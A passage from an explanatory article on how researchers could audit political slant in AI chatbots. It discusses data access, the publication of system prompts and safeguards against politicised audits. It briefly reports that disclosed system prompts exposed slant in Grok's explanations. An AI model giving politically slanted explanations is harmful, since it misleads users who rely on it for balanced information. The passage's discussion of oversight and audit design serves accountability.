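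Companies have resisted this kind of access. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for data access. Some caution is reasonable, because conversations with chatbots can contain medical or legal secrets. Researchers could answer many questions about slant with less risk to privacy if they had totals by topic, or a secure facility where they could analyse data without copying it.

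Disclosing system prompts, which exposed the slant in Grok's explanations, takes less work and reveals no user's data. But researchers can do little with a published prompt unless they can also run the model with and without each instruction. They also need some assurance that the published prompt is the one in use, and a dated record of changes to it.

Politics can still influence an audit, because someone has to approve the researchers and choose the topics. A government could favour auditors who share its views, and a company could favour those who rarely find fault. Publishing the test articles and scoring rules after each round would be one safeguard, because groups with different politics could then repeat the audit and challenge the result.
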